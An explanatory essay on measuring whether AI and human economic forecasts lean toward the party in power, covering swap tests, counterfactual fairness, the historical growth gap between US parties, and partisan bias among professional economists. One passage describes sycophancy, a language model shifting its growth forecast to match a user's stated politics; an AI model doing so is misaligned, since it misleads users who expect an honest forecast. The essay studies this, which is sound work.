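# Do AI forecasts of the economy change with the party in power? Measuring political bias in predictions

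## What does it mean for a forecast to depend on who is in power?

An AI forecast of the economy is politically biased if it is too optimistic when one party is in power or too pessimistic when another is. Economists have long looked for this bias in each other's forecasts. Researchers now look for it in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people have begun asking these models what will happen to growth, prices and jobs under different governments.

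In the *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), 32 forecasters expected the US economy to grow at an annual rate of 2.5 percent that quarter and 2.3 percent the next, with unemployment at 4.2 to 4.3 percent. The Philadelphia Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, runs this poll every quarter. A user could give a chatbot these figures and add, "Assume that the president throughout next year is a Democrat. By what percentage will real GDP grow next year?" (Real GDP is the value of everything a country produces, adjusted for inflation.) The user could then start a new conversation and enter the same text with "Democrat" changed to "Republican."

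Suppose the answers are 2.4 percent for the Democrat and 2.0 percent for the Republican. The economic data are identical, so either the party's name made the difference or chance did, since the same prompt sent twice can bring back two different numbers. Even a gap that survives many repetitions need not be prejudice. Parties differ on taxes, tariffs and spending, and a well-informed forecaster could have reasons to expect different growth from them. The gap amounts to *regime bias* only so far as it departs from the difference that the two governments would really make. (*Regime* here means whichever party, leader or government the question assumes to be in power, with no hint of dictatorship.)

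About half of US adults use chatbots, but Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, found that only 8 percent had used them for the 2026 elections. In a poll with a looser question, 21 percent had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10 percent wanted its help deciding whom to vote for (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Professional use may matter more for economic forecasts. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *Robot economists' rise*, write that AI tools can already do much of the work of think tanks, government agencies and consultancies. They cite a website of economic data and analysis that Jason Furman, Barack Obama's former chief White House economist, built with AI.

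### Forecasts and their errors

The 2.4 percent in the example is a point forecast, a single number for a quantity. A probability forecast gives the chance of an event. For example, in an earlier survey round of 2026, the Philadelphia Fed panel put the chance that real GDP would shrink in the current quarter at 17.9 percent. Both prompts in the example ask for a conditional forecast, which assumes that some event happens, such as "2.0 percent if the president is a Republican". Only one of the two presidents will hold office next year, so only one of the two forecasts can be checked against an outcome.

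The signed error of a forecast is the forecast minus the outcome. If the forecast was 2.4 percent growth and the economy grew by 1.9 percent, the signed error is +0.5 percentage points. If the economy grew by 2.9 percent instead, the signed error is −0.5 points. The absolute error is the signed error without its sign, so it is 0.5 points in both cases.

To detect political bias, we need the sign of a forecast's errors as well as their size. Suppose a forecaster is always half a point too optimistic under Democrats and half a point too pessimistic under Republicans. The average absolute error is 0.5 under each party, and if the parties govern for equally long, the average signed error over the whole record is zero. The tilt appears only in the signed errors for each party separately. Much of the research on AI forecasting does not report these, because it was designed to measure something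 else. *Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025), for instance, compares forecasts of euro-area inflation, growth and unemployment by OpenAI's GPT-4o with those of a panel of human experts, using mean absolute error, $\frac{1}{n}\sum|\hat{y}-y|$, where $\hat{y}$ is the forecast and $y$ the outcome. The model and the experts were about equally accurate, but either could have a political lean that this measure would not reveal.

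Probability forecasts need other measures, because a single event cannot show that "17.9 percent" was wrong. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 quarters a 20 percent chance of contraction, the economy should contract in about 20 of them. The Brier score is the squared distance between the probability and the outcome, $(p-o)^2$, averaged over all forecasts, where $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 17.9 percent forecast of contraction scores 0.03 if the economy grows and 0.67 if it shrinks. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25.

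A forecaster can also be well calibrated overall and still be biased toward one party. Suppose the economy contracts in 30 percent of quarters under one party and 10 percent under the other, and each party governs for the same number of quarters. A forecaster who always gives a 20 percent chance of contraction is perfectly calibrated over the whole record, but is ten points too low under the first party and ten points too high under the second. This forecaster gives the same answer whichever party the question names, so identical answers don't prove that a forecaster is fair.

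### Whose politics?

Politics can affect a forecast through the party named in the question, the person asking, or the forecaster. All three can change the same number, and a careless test won't separate their effects.

The opening pair of prompts varies only the party in office. A different experiment would keep the president the same and add a line about the user, such as "I have voted Republican all my life." That line carries no information about next year's growth, so if the forecast changes, the likely cause is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to fit its answer to the user's apparent beliefs. Phrases like "the Biden disaster" or "Trump's reckless tariffs" can also signal those beliefs. A model that predicts more growth under the user's own party may show no difference between the parties once a researcher averages over Republican and Democratic users.

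The familiar worry about human experts is that their own politics affects their forecasts, usually according to whether their side is in power. Whether professional economists forecast this way is a separate question with its own literature, but ordinary citizens show the pattern clearly when they judge official information. The presidency changed parties between 2024 and 2026, and AP-NORC (2026) found that over that period the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26 to 49 percent, while the share of Democrats fell from 72 to 41 percent.

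A language model may have a political lean from its training, and a user can also give it a political identity by assigning it a role, such as "You are a conservative economist." Iadisernia and Camassa cite an earlier experiment in which Ali Zarifhonarvar gave a model personal attributes, including a political orientation, and its inflation expectations showed the same partisan slant found in surveys of real people. This is evidence that a model can imitate a partisan, but not of what it would forecast without an assigned role, which is what concerns most users.

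Roles without politics seem to have much less effect. Iadisernia and Camassa gave GPT-4o 2,368 different expert biographies, screened for neutrality among other things, and found no gain in accuracy over prompts with no biography. The simulated experts also barely disagreed with each other. The standard deviation of their forecasts for next year's inflation was typically 0.04 percentage points, against 0.24 among the human experts. Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, got a somewhat different result for the United States. They built their roles from the education, employers and job titles of the survey's actual panelists, and leaving those details out raised the average error on real GDP by 4 to 15 percent. Their roles did not include party, so neither study measured how far a political role would have moved the forecasts.

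Hansen and colleagues do offer a useful way to write the problem down. They treat a human forecast as the best forecast that the available information allows, plus a personal error, and split that error in two:

$$\Delta_{i,t} = \gamma(w_{i,t}) + e_{i,t}$$

Here $\Delta_{i,t}$ is the error of forecaster $i$ at time $t$, $w_{i,t}$ represents the forecaster's characteristics, $\gamma$ is the part of the error due to those characteristics, and $e_{i,t}$ is the rest. Political allegiance would be one more entry in $w_{i,t}$. Human bias could also reach a machine through its inputs. The study's models received the human panel's previous median forecast, and removing it raised the error on real GDP by between 53 and 757 percent. A model that relies this heavily on human forecasts will probably adopt any slant they share.

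### What a language model does with the question

Some AI forecasters cannot respond to a party's name. The Czech National Bank has a machine-learning model whose average error on quarterly GDP is 0.22 percentage points, against 0.21 for the bank's economists, according to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026). This kind of model uses columns of numbers, so the governing party is not among its inputs unless someone adds a column for it. Language models process text, so a party's name in the prompt can affect their forecasts.

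Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, and repeats. It learns to do this in *pretraining*, when developers adjust the model until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. That text includes tables of growth figures, but also campaign speeches, opinion columns and decades of argument over which party is better for the economy. Pretraining does not separate the figures from the arguments, so a gap between forecasts of 2.4 and 2.0 percent could come from either.

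Developers then have people compare the model's answers and train it to give more answers like the ones they prefer. This could narrow or widen a party gap. Favoring even-handed answers would bring the two forecasts closer together, whether or not the evidence supports that, while favoring answers that agree with the rater would encourage sycophancy.

The *prompt* is everything the model receives when it answers, including any instructions from the company that runs the chatbot, which the user may never see. Answers to the same prompt can vary because the model normally picks each word at random, with likelier words picked more often. A single pair of answers is therefore very weak evidence. Iadisernia and Camassa collected 100 forecasts without a role for each round of the European survey, and Hansen and colleagues ran their simulations both with and without this randomness.

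A model's *training cutoff* is the date its pretraining text ends. If a question concerns growth in a year before the cutoff, the model may simply repeat the published figure from that text. Researchers call the resulting appearance of skill *lookahead bias*. It is a particular problem for political tests, because a model that has memorized how the economy did under each past president can look accurate and fair about all of them. To guard against this, Iadisernia and Camassa reported separate results for the six survey rounds from early 2024 to mid-2025, which they place after GPT-4o's cutoff. GPT-4o remained competitive with the human panel in those rounds, but six rounds is a short record and newer models have since replaced GPT-4o.

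Many current systems also search for recent news before they answer, a step called *retrieval*. Cassi AI's forecasting system breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent material on each, and filters the results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model combines their reasoning. Retrieval makes forecasts better informed, but it complicates the opening experiment because a search about the economy under a Republican president will return different articles from a search about the economy under a Democratic one, and the articles may be slanted themselves. A researcher who wants to isolate the effect of the party's name can put the same material into every prompt. Iadisernia and Camassa included the date, the full text of the European Central Bank's latest press release, and a set of current economic figures in every prompt.

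### How good AI forecasters are now

On general questions about the near future, the best AI systems have almost caught up with the best human forecasters. Metaculus, a website where people and programs put probabilities on coming events, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. They had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. The score for a question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the true outcome. The bots therefore typically gave the true outcome a probability about 18 percent lower than the professionals did in the earlier contest, and about a quarter of one percent lower in the later one. Two equally good teams would show a gap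 at least as large as the later one about 94 times in 100 (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The near-tie also applies only to the strongest bots, since a team of all 274 entrants trailed by 12.08 points.

A second comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reaches a similar conclusion. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accuracy, and by July 2026 the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from them. On questions generated automatically from data series, including economic ones, AI had matched them in May. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from those.

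Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the finding. The company, which sells the superforecasters' services, argues that an AI anchored to market prices will move with the market even when it overreacts to news. That is a fair objection to some systems. But the company also cites the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, which had disappeared by 2026. The forecaster Robert de Neufville is among those who changed their minds. He had written a year earlier that the best models could not compete with top humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he considers them close. He works with an AI forecasting company.

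These results make it more likely that people will rely on AI forecasts, but they provide almost no evidence about political bias. A tournament score combines all questions, regardless of which party they concern, and every question in the summer 2026 round closed under the same US president. A bot that greatly underestimated how well the economy does under Democratic presidents would have lost no points for it.

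## When is a difference between parties a bias, and when is it knowledge?

A model's *swap gap* is the average difference between its forecasts when only the named party or policy changes. A model that forecasts 2.4 percent growth under a Democratic president and 2.0 percent under a Republican one has a swap gap of 0.4 percentage points. Whether that is too much depends on which standard we apply. *Invariance* requires a gap of zero, because the economic data are the same in both questions. *Conditional unbiasedness* requires the forecaster's errors to average zero under each party, so the forecasts may differ as much as the outcomes would. If the two parties would produce different growth, no forecaster can meet both standards.

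### Invariance and counterfactual fairness

Invariance resembles an idea from research on discrimination by algorithms. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a prediction about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. To apply this to economic forecasts, let $R$ be the governing party (in place of a person's race or sex), $X$ the observed facts, $U$ the background conditions that nobody observes directly, and $\hat{Y}$ the forecast. The condition becomes

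$$P(\hat{Y}_{R\leftarrow A}(U)=y \mid X=x, R=A) = P(\hat{Y}_{R\leftarrow B}(U)=y \mid X=x, R=A)$$

for every possible forecast $y$. The left side describes the forecast with party A in office. The right side describes the forecast in an imagined world where B took office instead, under the same background conditions.

Counterfactual fairness requires a forecast to stay the same in an imagined world where the other party holds power, even though everything the party causes, including taxes, tariffs and appointments, changes too. Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor passes this test if it uses only facts that the protected attribute, here the party in power, does not affect. An economic forecaster who followed this rule could use the oil price on election day but would have to ignore the new government's budget.

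Deleting the party's name would not be enough to prevent bias. In one of the paper's examples, aggressive drivers like red cars, and so do members of a certain race, who drive no more dangerously than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge that group, even if it never asks about race. Similarly, a question about "a president who has promised a tariff on all imports" may reveal the party without naming it.

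The condition can also rule out perfect forecasts. Suppose race affects whether people repay their loans because prejudiced employers refuse to hire some of them. A program that predicted every default correctly would be unfair by this definition. Kusner and colleagues accept that result because they don't want a bank's decisions to pass on an injustice that borrowers could not control. The argument is much weaker for political parties. A party suffers no injustice when a forecaster correctly predicts the effects of its policies, and parties compete for office to govern differently. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) cautions that notions of fairness can mislead when they conflict with the actual causes. A rule that every government must be equally good for growth could easily mislead in this way.

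### Zero average error under each party

Conditional unbiasedness allows a forecaster to use whatever the party's identity reveals, as long as the errors do not lean. With $\hat{y}$ for the forecast and $y$ for the outcome, it requires

$$E[\hat{y}-y \mid A]=0 \quad\text{and}\quad E[\hat{y}-y \mid B]=0.$$

*Regime bias* is the difference between these two average errors. If both parties would start from the same economic conditions, it equals the swap gap minus the true difference in outcomes:

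$$\text{regime bias} = E[\hat{y}-y \mid A]-E[\hat{y}-y \mid B] = (\hat{y}_A-\hat{y}_B)-(y_A-y_B).$$

A positive number means that the forecaster leans toward A, and a negative number means a lean toward B.

Economists have a standard test for bias that needs only a small change to cover this case. In *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) fitted a straight line to past outcomes $y_t$ and forecasts $\hat{y}_t$, $y_t=\alpha+\beta\hat{y}_t+v_t$, where $v_t$ is the residual. Good forecasts should give $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$. If $\alpha$ differs from zero while $\beta$ is 1, the forecasts are consistently too high or too low. If $\beta$ is below 1, the forecasts are too extreme, and moving them toward the average would have improved them.

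To look for regime bias, we can add a variable $D_t$ that is 1 when party A governs and 0 when B does:

$$y_t=\alpha+\beta\hat{y}_t+\delta D_t+v_t.$$

When $\beta$ is 1, the regime bias is $-\delta$. A nonzero $\delta$ means that the forecaster gave too little or too much weight to the fact that A was in office.

The forecasts that Mincer and Zarnowitz studied show how little data such a test may have. One group of business forecasters expected US national output to average $447.3 billion a year from 1953 to 1963, when it actually averaged $458.1 billion. That is a clear pessimistic bias. But Democrats held the White House for only three of those eleven years, so a party term would have rested on three observations. (How many outcomes a reliable test needs is a matter for later.)

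### How the two standards conflict

Suppose that growth would truly be 3.0 percent under party A and 2.5 percent under party B, and that four models make these forecasts:

| Forecast under A | Forecast under B | Swap gap | Error under A | Error under B | Regime bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.75 | 2.75 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.5 |
| 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
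| 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model that answers 3.0 and 2.0 has the right party ahead but doubles the difference, so half of its swap gap is knowledge and half is bias. The model that answers 2.75 both times passes a test of invariance perfectly, yet it leans toward B as strongly as the 3.0-and-2.0 model leans toward A. It overestimates growth under B by a quarter point and underestimates growth under A by the same amount.

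The model that forecasts 3.5 and 3.0 is the least accurate of the four. Its forecasts are too high by the same amount under both parties, so it fails conditional unbiasedness but has zero regime bias. A swap test alone could not distinguish it from the flawless model that forecasts 3.0 and 2.5, since both have a gap of 0.5 between the parties.

The arithmetic is easy here because the table assumes we know the true difference. We can't observe that difference directly, because only one party governs at a time, so the usual substitute is the historical record.

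### Growth under Democratic and Republican presidents

The best-known study of that record, Blinder and Watson's *Presidents and the U.S. Economy* (2014), covered 16 complete presidential terms from 1949 to early 2013, seven Democratic and nine Republican. Real GDP grew by an average of 4.35 percent a year under Democrats and 2.54 percent under Republicans, a gap of 1.80 percentage points after rounding. Over a four-year term, that compounds to 18.6 percent growth under Democrats and 10.6 percent under Republicans. The economy was in recession for an average of 1.1 quarters per Democratic term and 4.6 quarters per Republican term.

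Sixteen terms is a small sample, so Blinder and Watson checked whether chance could have produced the gap. They repeatedly shuffled the party labels among the terms and recalculated the gap each time. A gap as large as the real one appeared in about 1 percent of the shuffles. They also found that the party controlling Congress made almost no difference to growth.

To look for causes, they then estimated how each candidate, such as a sudden rise in oil prices, usually affects growth in the following quarters, and compared its total effect under each party. Over the longest period for which they had all the data, the gap was 1.87 points. Oil prices accounted for 0.49 points of it, productivity for 0.31 and defense spending for 0.22, mostly because of the Korean War. Together these explain 1.02 points, or 55 percent of the gap, and the rest remains unexplained. Tax changes explained none of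 it, and monetary policy, if anything, favored growth under Republicans. Blinder and Watson conclude that the factors they could identify were mostly good luck, "with perhaps a touch of 'good policy.'" Luck and policy are hard to separate, because a war in the Persian Gulf can raise oil prices and government research can raise productivity.

Later data have not removed the gap, but its size depends heavily on the method and the period. Frankel (2024), in *The Historical Puzzle of US Economic Performance under Democrats vs. Republicans*, extended the record to 19 terms, through most of Joe Biden's. Frankel, a former White House economist, found growth of 4.23 percent under Democrats and 2.36 percent under Republicans. Growth also rose all five times a Democrat succeeded a Republican and fell all five times a Republican succeeded a Democrat. Frankel puts the odds of this happening by chance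 at 1 in 1,024, the same as ten heads in a row. That overstates the evidence, because the comparisons overlap. Jimmy Carter's record, for instance, is compared with both Gerald Ford's and Ronald Reagan's. If growth under each president were an independent random draw, the odds would be about 1 in 140.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Economic performance is stronger when Democrats hold the White House* gives a smaller difference for nearly the same years, with growth of 3.79 percent under Democrats and 2.60 percent under Republicans. The institute starts each president's record in the third quarter of the first year and measures growth over the previous four quarters, which mixes the end of one presidency with the start of the next. Since 1981 the figures are 2.90 and 2.51 percent, a gap of 0.39 points. Blinder and Watson had already found that the gap shrank as they added more recent terms,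 from 4.14 points in data ending with Dwight Eisenhower to 2.36 points in data ending with George H. W. Bush. None of these studies covers the Republican presidency that began in 2025.

Going further back also weakens the pattern. *Are Stock Returns and Output Growth Higher Under Democrats?* (Fair, 2021) covers 27 administrations, from Woodrow Wilson's first to Donald Trump's first. Average growth was still higher under Democrats, but it varied so much between administrations that the difference was not statistically significant. Adding ten administrations from before Wilson did not change that. Similarly, Blinder and Watson found that average growth from 1875 to 1947 was faster under Democrats, but faster under Republicans if Franklin Roosevelt's years in office are excluded.

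### What a forecaster may infer from the record

A model that repeated the historical averages would have a swap gap of about 1.8 points in favor of Democrats, which would be a poor forecast. The part of the gap due to oil shocks is little help in forecasting the economy under the next president, unless there is some reason to expect oil prices to behave better under one party again. The unexplained part could reflect something that Democratic presidents do, or luck that nobody has measured. A model also should not apply the pattern to other countries. Blinder and Watson found a similar gap in Canada, whose economy moves closely with the US economy, but none in Germany, and very small and statistically insignificant advantages for the right in Britain and France.

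One way to decide how much of the gap to believe is to combine it with a prior judgment about how much presidents matter. Suppose that, before looking at the record, a forecaster expects no difference between the parties on average, but thinks the true difference could easily be $\tau$ points in either direction (a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$). If the record shows a gap of $g$ with standard error $s$, the forecaster should expect a future gap of

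$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,g.$$

Blinder and Watson's figures are $g=1.80$ and $s=0.64$. A forecaster who doubts that presidents have much influence, with $\tau=0.3$, should expect a gap of about 0.3 points. One who thinks they could matter a lot, with $\tau=1$, should expect about 1.3. Two careful forecasters could therefore read the same record and have very different swap gaps without either being prejudiced. The 0.4-point gap in the opening example would be unremarkable. If both forecasters first removed the half of the 1.80-point gap that looks like luck, their estimates would fall to about 0.16 and 0.64 points.

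There is direct evidence that it was reasonable for forecasters to ignore the president's party in the past. Blinder and Watson examined whether adding the party to a simple statistical model would have improved its forecasts at the time, and found that it would have helped trivially or not at all. The gap between the parties can be estimated fairly precisely from the whole record, but a forecaster in 1975 or 1990 had fewer presidential terms to learn from and would have estimated it badly.

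Human forecasters predicted almost the same growth under both parties. Blinder and Watson took forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters from the first quarter of each presidential term, from Richard Nixon's first to Barack Obama's first, and compared them with growth over the following year. The panel expected growth to average 3.1 percent under Democrats and 3.2 percent under Republicans, but it actually averaged 3.5 and 1.0 percent. The gap between the parties (Democrats minus Republicans) was −0.1 points in the forecasts and 2.5 in the outcomes, so the panel's measured regime bias was −2.6 points, a large lean toward Republicans.

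It would be a mistake to call this prejudice, because the sample has only eleven terms and one of them strongly affects the average. At the start of Reagan's presidency, the panel expected 3.0 percent growth, and the economy shrank by 2.5 percent. That miss alone contributes about 0.8 points to the average Republican error of 2.2. A regime bias measured on a short record therefore reflects luck as well as judgment, so a forecaster who used all the available information could still show a large bias. A prejudiced forecaster could also show a small one if events happened to match the prejudice.

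### "If A wins" and "because A won"

The record has another problem that data from more presidential terms would not solve. The state of the economy affects whom voters choose as president, so "What will growth be if A wins?" and "What difference would A make to growth?" can have different correct answers.

Imagine a country that is in a slump before half of its elections and in a boom before the other half. Growth is 4 percent a year after a slump, as the economy recovers, and 2 percent after a boom. The government has no influence on either figure. Voters choose party A in 80 percent of slump elections and 20 percent of boom elections. Eighty percent of A's terms therefore follow a slump, and average growth under each party is

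$$E[y \mid A\text{ wins}] = 0.8\times4+0.2\times2=3.6, \qquad E[y \mid B\text{ wins}] = 0.2\times4+0.8\times2=2.4.$$

Growth averaged 1.2 percentage points higher under A than under B, but A did nothing to cause the difference. If a coin toss had decided which party took office, growth would have averaged 3.0 percent under both. Statisticians write this as $E[y \mid do(A)]=E[y \mid do(B)]=3.0$, where *do* means that someone sets the winner from outside instead of waiting to see who wins.

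Now suppose a user asks a model about an election ten years away. Nobody knows whether the country will be in a slump by then, but a victory for A would be a sign that it was. The correct conditional forecasts are 3.6 percent if A wins and 2.4 percent if B wins. An investor preparing for either result should use these numbers, but a voter deciding between the parties should not, since the choice doesn't affect growth. If the prompt specifies that the election is next month and the country is in a slump, the two kinds of question again have the same answer, 4 percent under either party. Supplying current economic data removes much of the ambiguity, though an election result can still reveal something that the data missed.

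Several researchers think the United States works like this imaginary country. Riedl (2022), in *Presidents as Economic Managers*, points out that whenever the economy was booming in an election without an incumbent (1988, 2000 and 2016), voters chose a Republican. They kept Republicans in office until a recession, then chose a Democrat (1992, 2008 and 2020). Riedl also sorted the eleven presidential terms since 1977 by their starting unemployment rate. Growth averaged 2.8 percent in the six terms that began with a weak economy and 2.4 percent in the five that began with a strong one.

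Blinder and Watson tested the rebound explanation and rejected it. Growth in the outgoing president's final year averaged 0.6 percent when Democrats took over from Republicans and 3.8 percent when Republicans took over from Democrats. Fast growth in one year usually means decent growth in the next, which should have helped Republicans. Their statistical model, which allowed for unusually rapid growth after recessions, predicted first-year growth of 3.4 percent for Democratic terms and 3.2 percent for Republican ones. The actual figures were 4.7 and 0.6 percent, so a predictable rebound accounted for only 0.2 points of the 4.1-point difference.

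The political scientist James Campbell reached the opposite conclusion in *The Economic Records of the Presidents*, arguing that the party difference comes from failing to account for the delayed effects of the economy each president inherits. According to a summary on the political science website Good Authority, the economy was in recession each time a Republican became responsible for it after a Democrat. That seems incompatible with the 3.8 percent growth that Blinder and Watson say Republicans inherited. The disagreement appears to depend on when a president's responsibility begins. Blinder and Watson assign only the first quarter of a new term to the previous president. Much of the gap arises in the first year, so assigning that whole year to the previous president would attribute several recessions under Republicans to their Democratic predecessors. Neither rule is obviously right.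 Reagan's recession began within six months of his inauguration, before his policies could have done much, and Carter had appointed Paul Volcker, the central banker whose campaign against inflation helped cause it.

The state of the economy could also affect elections in ways that growth figures do not capture. *Political Cycles and Stock Returns* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2020) presents a model driven by people's willingness to take risks. After a crisis, people become more cautious. More of them want a safety net, so they vote for Democrats, and fewer of them start businesses. Those who still do are the most skilled, which makes the private sector more productive. If public services add enough to that productivity, the economy grows faster. Growth then makes people more willing to take risks, and they vote for Republicans. As the model predicts, four measures of caution tend to fall during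 Democratic presidencies. In this account, caution produces both the Democratic victory and part of the later growth, so a conditional forecast should favor Democrats by more than a causal one. However, Pástor and Veronesi developed the theory mainly for stock returns, and it explains faster growth only under the added assumption about public services.

Bonaparte (2026) used a natural experiment based on changes in election-day weather in the 50 largest US cities. Weather can affect who turns out to vote but should have no direct effect on the later economy. With this method, the advantage in stock returns under Democratic presidents shrank and often reversed. This is the most direct evidence here that a party's record can be a misleading guide to its effects, but it concerns the stock market, and GDP may not behave the same way.

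### The label and the policies behind it

Even a purely causal question leaves one ambiguity. When we change "Democrat" to "Republican" in a prompt, we change a word, and we also change the policies that a reader would expect. A model could react to either. Write $f(p,\pi)$ for a model's forecast when the prompt names party $p$ and specifies the policies $\pi$, and let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the programs that the model expects from each party. The swap gap then splits into two parts:

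$$f(A,\pi_A)-f(B,\pi_B)=\underbrace{f(A,\pi_A)-f(B,\pi_A)}_{\text{label effect}}+\underbrace{f(B,\pi_A)-f(B,\pi_B)}_{\text{policy effect}}.$$

Suppose a model forecasts 3.0 percent for party A with A's program, 2.8 percent for party B with A's program, and 2.0 percent for B with its own. The swap gap is 1.0 percentage point, of which the label accounts for 0.2 and the policies for 0.8. Kusner and colleagues mention a "path-specific" version of their definition that fits this case, in which a protected attribute may affect the prediction by some routes but not others. A forecaster could let the party affect the forecast through its policies but not through its name alone.

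The case for invariance is strongest when the policy is fixed. If Congress has already passed a tax cut and the prompt gives its full terms, the name of the party that wrote it should have almost no bearing on next year's growth. If a model predicts more growth from the same law under a different party label, the difference is usually unjustified. Invariance is also more practical to test here, because anyone can measure a label effect today, without waiting years for the outcomes needed to measure regime bias.

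A label might still have a real effect if people in the economy react to it. Consumers who trust a new president may spend more, which would make the optimism partly come true. Blinder and Watson found little sign that elections themselves change people's optimism. At three handovers from a Republican to a Democrat, an index of small-business optimism rose by 0.2 points on average, and at two handovers in the other direction it fell by 2.0. Consumers' expectations did explain up to 0.2 points of the growth gap, though Blinder and Watson had trouble separating them from growth abroad. An effect of that size is too small to justify a large label effect, but it is a reason not to treat a gap of 0.1 points as proof of prejudice.

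The party label can also be informative when a policy is only a promise. Two candidates may announce the same spending plan, but one may lead a party that has blocked such plans for years. A forecaster who doubts that the plan would pass under that candidate is using evidence about the party, and a prompt that doesn't specify whether the plan passes encourages this reasoning.

If the prompt names only a party, not its policies, it makes little sense to require the same forecast for both parties. Suppose party B's candidate has promised a broad tariff and party A's opposes it. A forecaster thinks the tariff would cut next year's growth by 0.6 percentage points and has a 50 percent chance of taking effect if B wins. With everything else equal, the growth forecast should be 0.3 points lower under B, and a forecaster who gave identical numbers would be hiding a belief the user had asked for.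 The 0.3-point gap could still be biased, because the forecaster may have exaggerated the damage from tariffs or the chance that B would impose them. Comparing forecasts that differ only in the party named would not reveal either error.

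## Do economists forecast higher growth when their own party governs?

American economists forecast faster growth, relative to their colleagues, when their own party holds the White House. The gap is about 0.4 percentage points and appears almost entirely under Republican presidents. The evidence comes from one research project, Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert's *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2025). Kay and colleagues compared economists of different parties who faced the same president and the same data in the same month. A test of an AI model can instead change the party named in the question.

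Earlier surveys found that households' views of the economy depend heavily on whether their party is in power. Professional economists are a harder test of partisan bias because their job is to be accurate.

### Matching forecasters to parties

Most surveys of forecasters, including the Philadelphia Fed's, keep individual answers anonymous, but the Wall Street Journal prints each economist's name next to the forecast. Its panel has 25 to 50 members at a time, most at banks and others at universities, consultancies and investment firms. The newspaper ran the survey twice a year from 1986 to early 2003, then monthly until early 2021, and quarterly after that.

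The most detailed results are in slides that Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues (2023) presented in July under the same title as the later paper. They searched for economists' campaign donations, voter registrations and political jobs. They counted an economist as a supporter of a party if the economist gave it more than 80 percent of their donations or had served in the administration of a president from that party.

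The researchers found political records for 126 of the 233 forecasters. They dropped independents and anyone who had donated to both parties, switched registration, had conflicting records, or appeared in the survey only as part of a team. That left 111 economists, of whom 55 were Democrats and 56 were Republicans.

### Difference-in-differences

If Republican economists forecast more growth than Democratic ones under a Republican president, they might just be more optimistic in general. Comparing the same economists under two presidents is not enough either, because the economy may also have changed. *Difference-in-differences* deals with both problems by measuring how much the gap between the two groups changes when the other party takes office.

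These are the average forecasts for growth two quarters ahead, in percent:

| | Democratic economists | Republican economists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic president | 2.60 | 2.64 | −0.04 |
| Republican president | 2.68 | 3.11 | −0.44 |

Under Democratic presidents, the two groups gave nearly the same forecasts, with Democratic economists predicting 0.04 points less growth than Republican ones. Under Republican presidents, they predicted 0.44 points less (the averages in the table are rounded). The difference-in-differences is −0.04 − (−0.44) = 0.40 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.11, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If Republican economists were always half a point more optimistic, that half point would appear in both rows and cancel out, as would a slump that lowered everyone's forecasts equally.

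The panel's membership changed over time, however. Economists stayed for about six years on average, so the Democrats who took part under George W. Bush were not all the same people who took part under Barack Obama. If several habitual pessimists happened to join while Bush was president, their temperament would look like politics. To prevent this, Kay and colleagues also estimated

$$y_{j,t}=\gamma_j+\gamma_t+\beta\,(Dem_j\times Pres_t)+\varepsilon_{j,t}.$$

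Here $y_{j,t}$ is the forecast of economist $j$ in month $t$. $Dem_j$ is 1 if the economist is a Democrat, and $Pres_t$ is 1 if the president is a Democrat. The *fixed effect* $\gamma_j$ captures how optimistic each economist usually is, and the fixed effect $\gamma_t$ captures whatever moved all forecasts in that month. The partisan effect, $\beta$, is 0.45 points with a standard error of 0.10, based on 6,375 forecasts.

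This estimate holds up well. Allowing the two groups to react differently to recessions lowers it to 0.41. Identifying party by donations alone gives 0.44, and by voter registration alone 0.47. Leaving out one president at a time (with Ronald Reagan and the elder Bush combined) gives estimates between 0.37 and 0.50, with the lowest when Donald Trump is left out. Dropping the most extreme 10 percent of forecasts lowers the estimate the most, to 0.30, so a few unusual forecasts account for some, but not most, of the gap.

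The timing of the gap also suggests a political cause. In a February 2023 draft, Kay and colleagues tracked the difference between Democrats' and Republicans' forecasts month by month around two elections. In the half year before Trump's victory in 2016, the two groups' forecasts did not differ significantly. Nine months after it, the Democrats' forecasts had fallen by about half a point relative to the Republicans'. In the nine months after Obama's victory in 2008, the Democrats' forecasts rose by about 0.7 points relative to the Republicans', although that estimate is noisier and only marginally significant.

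Control of Congress also seems to matter. The slides use an index that runs from 0, when Republicans hold the presidency, House and Senate, to 7, when Democrats hold all three. Each step up the index raises Democratic economists' forecasts by 0.08 points relative to Republican ones. Around midterm elections, when Congress can change hands but the president stays, the effect is 0.09 points. Including Congress provides more changes of power to study, since the record contains few changes of president.

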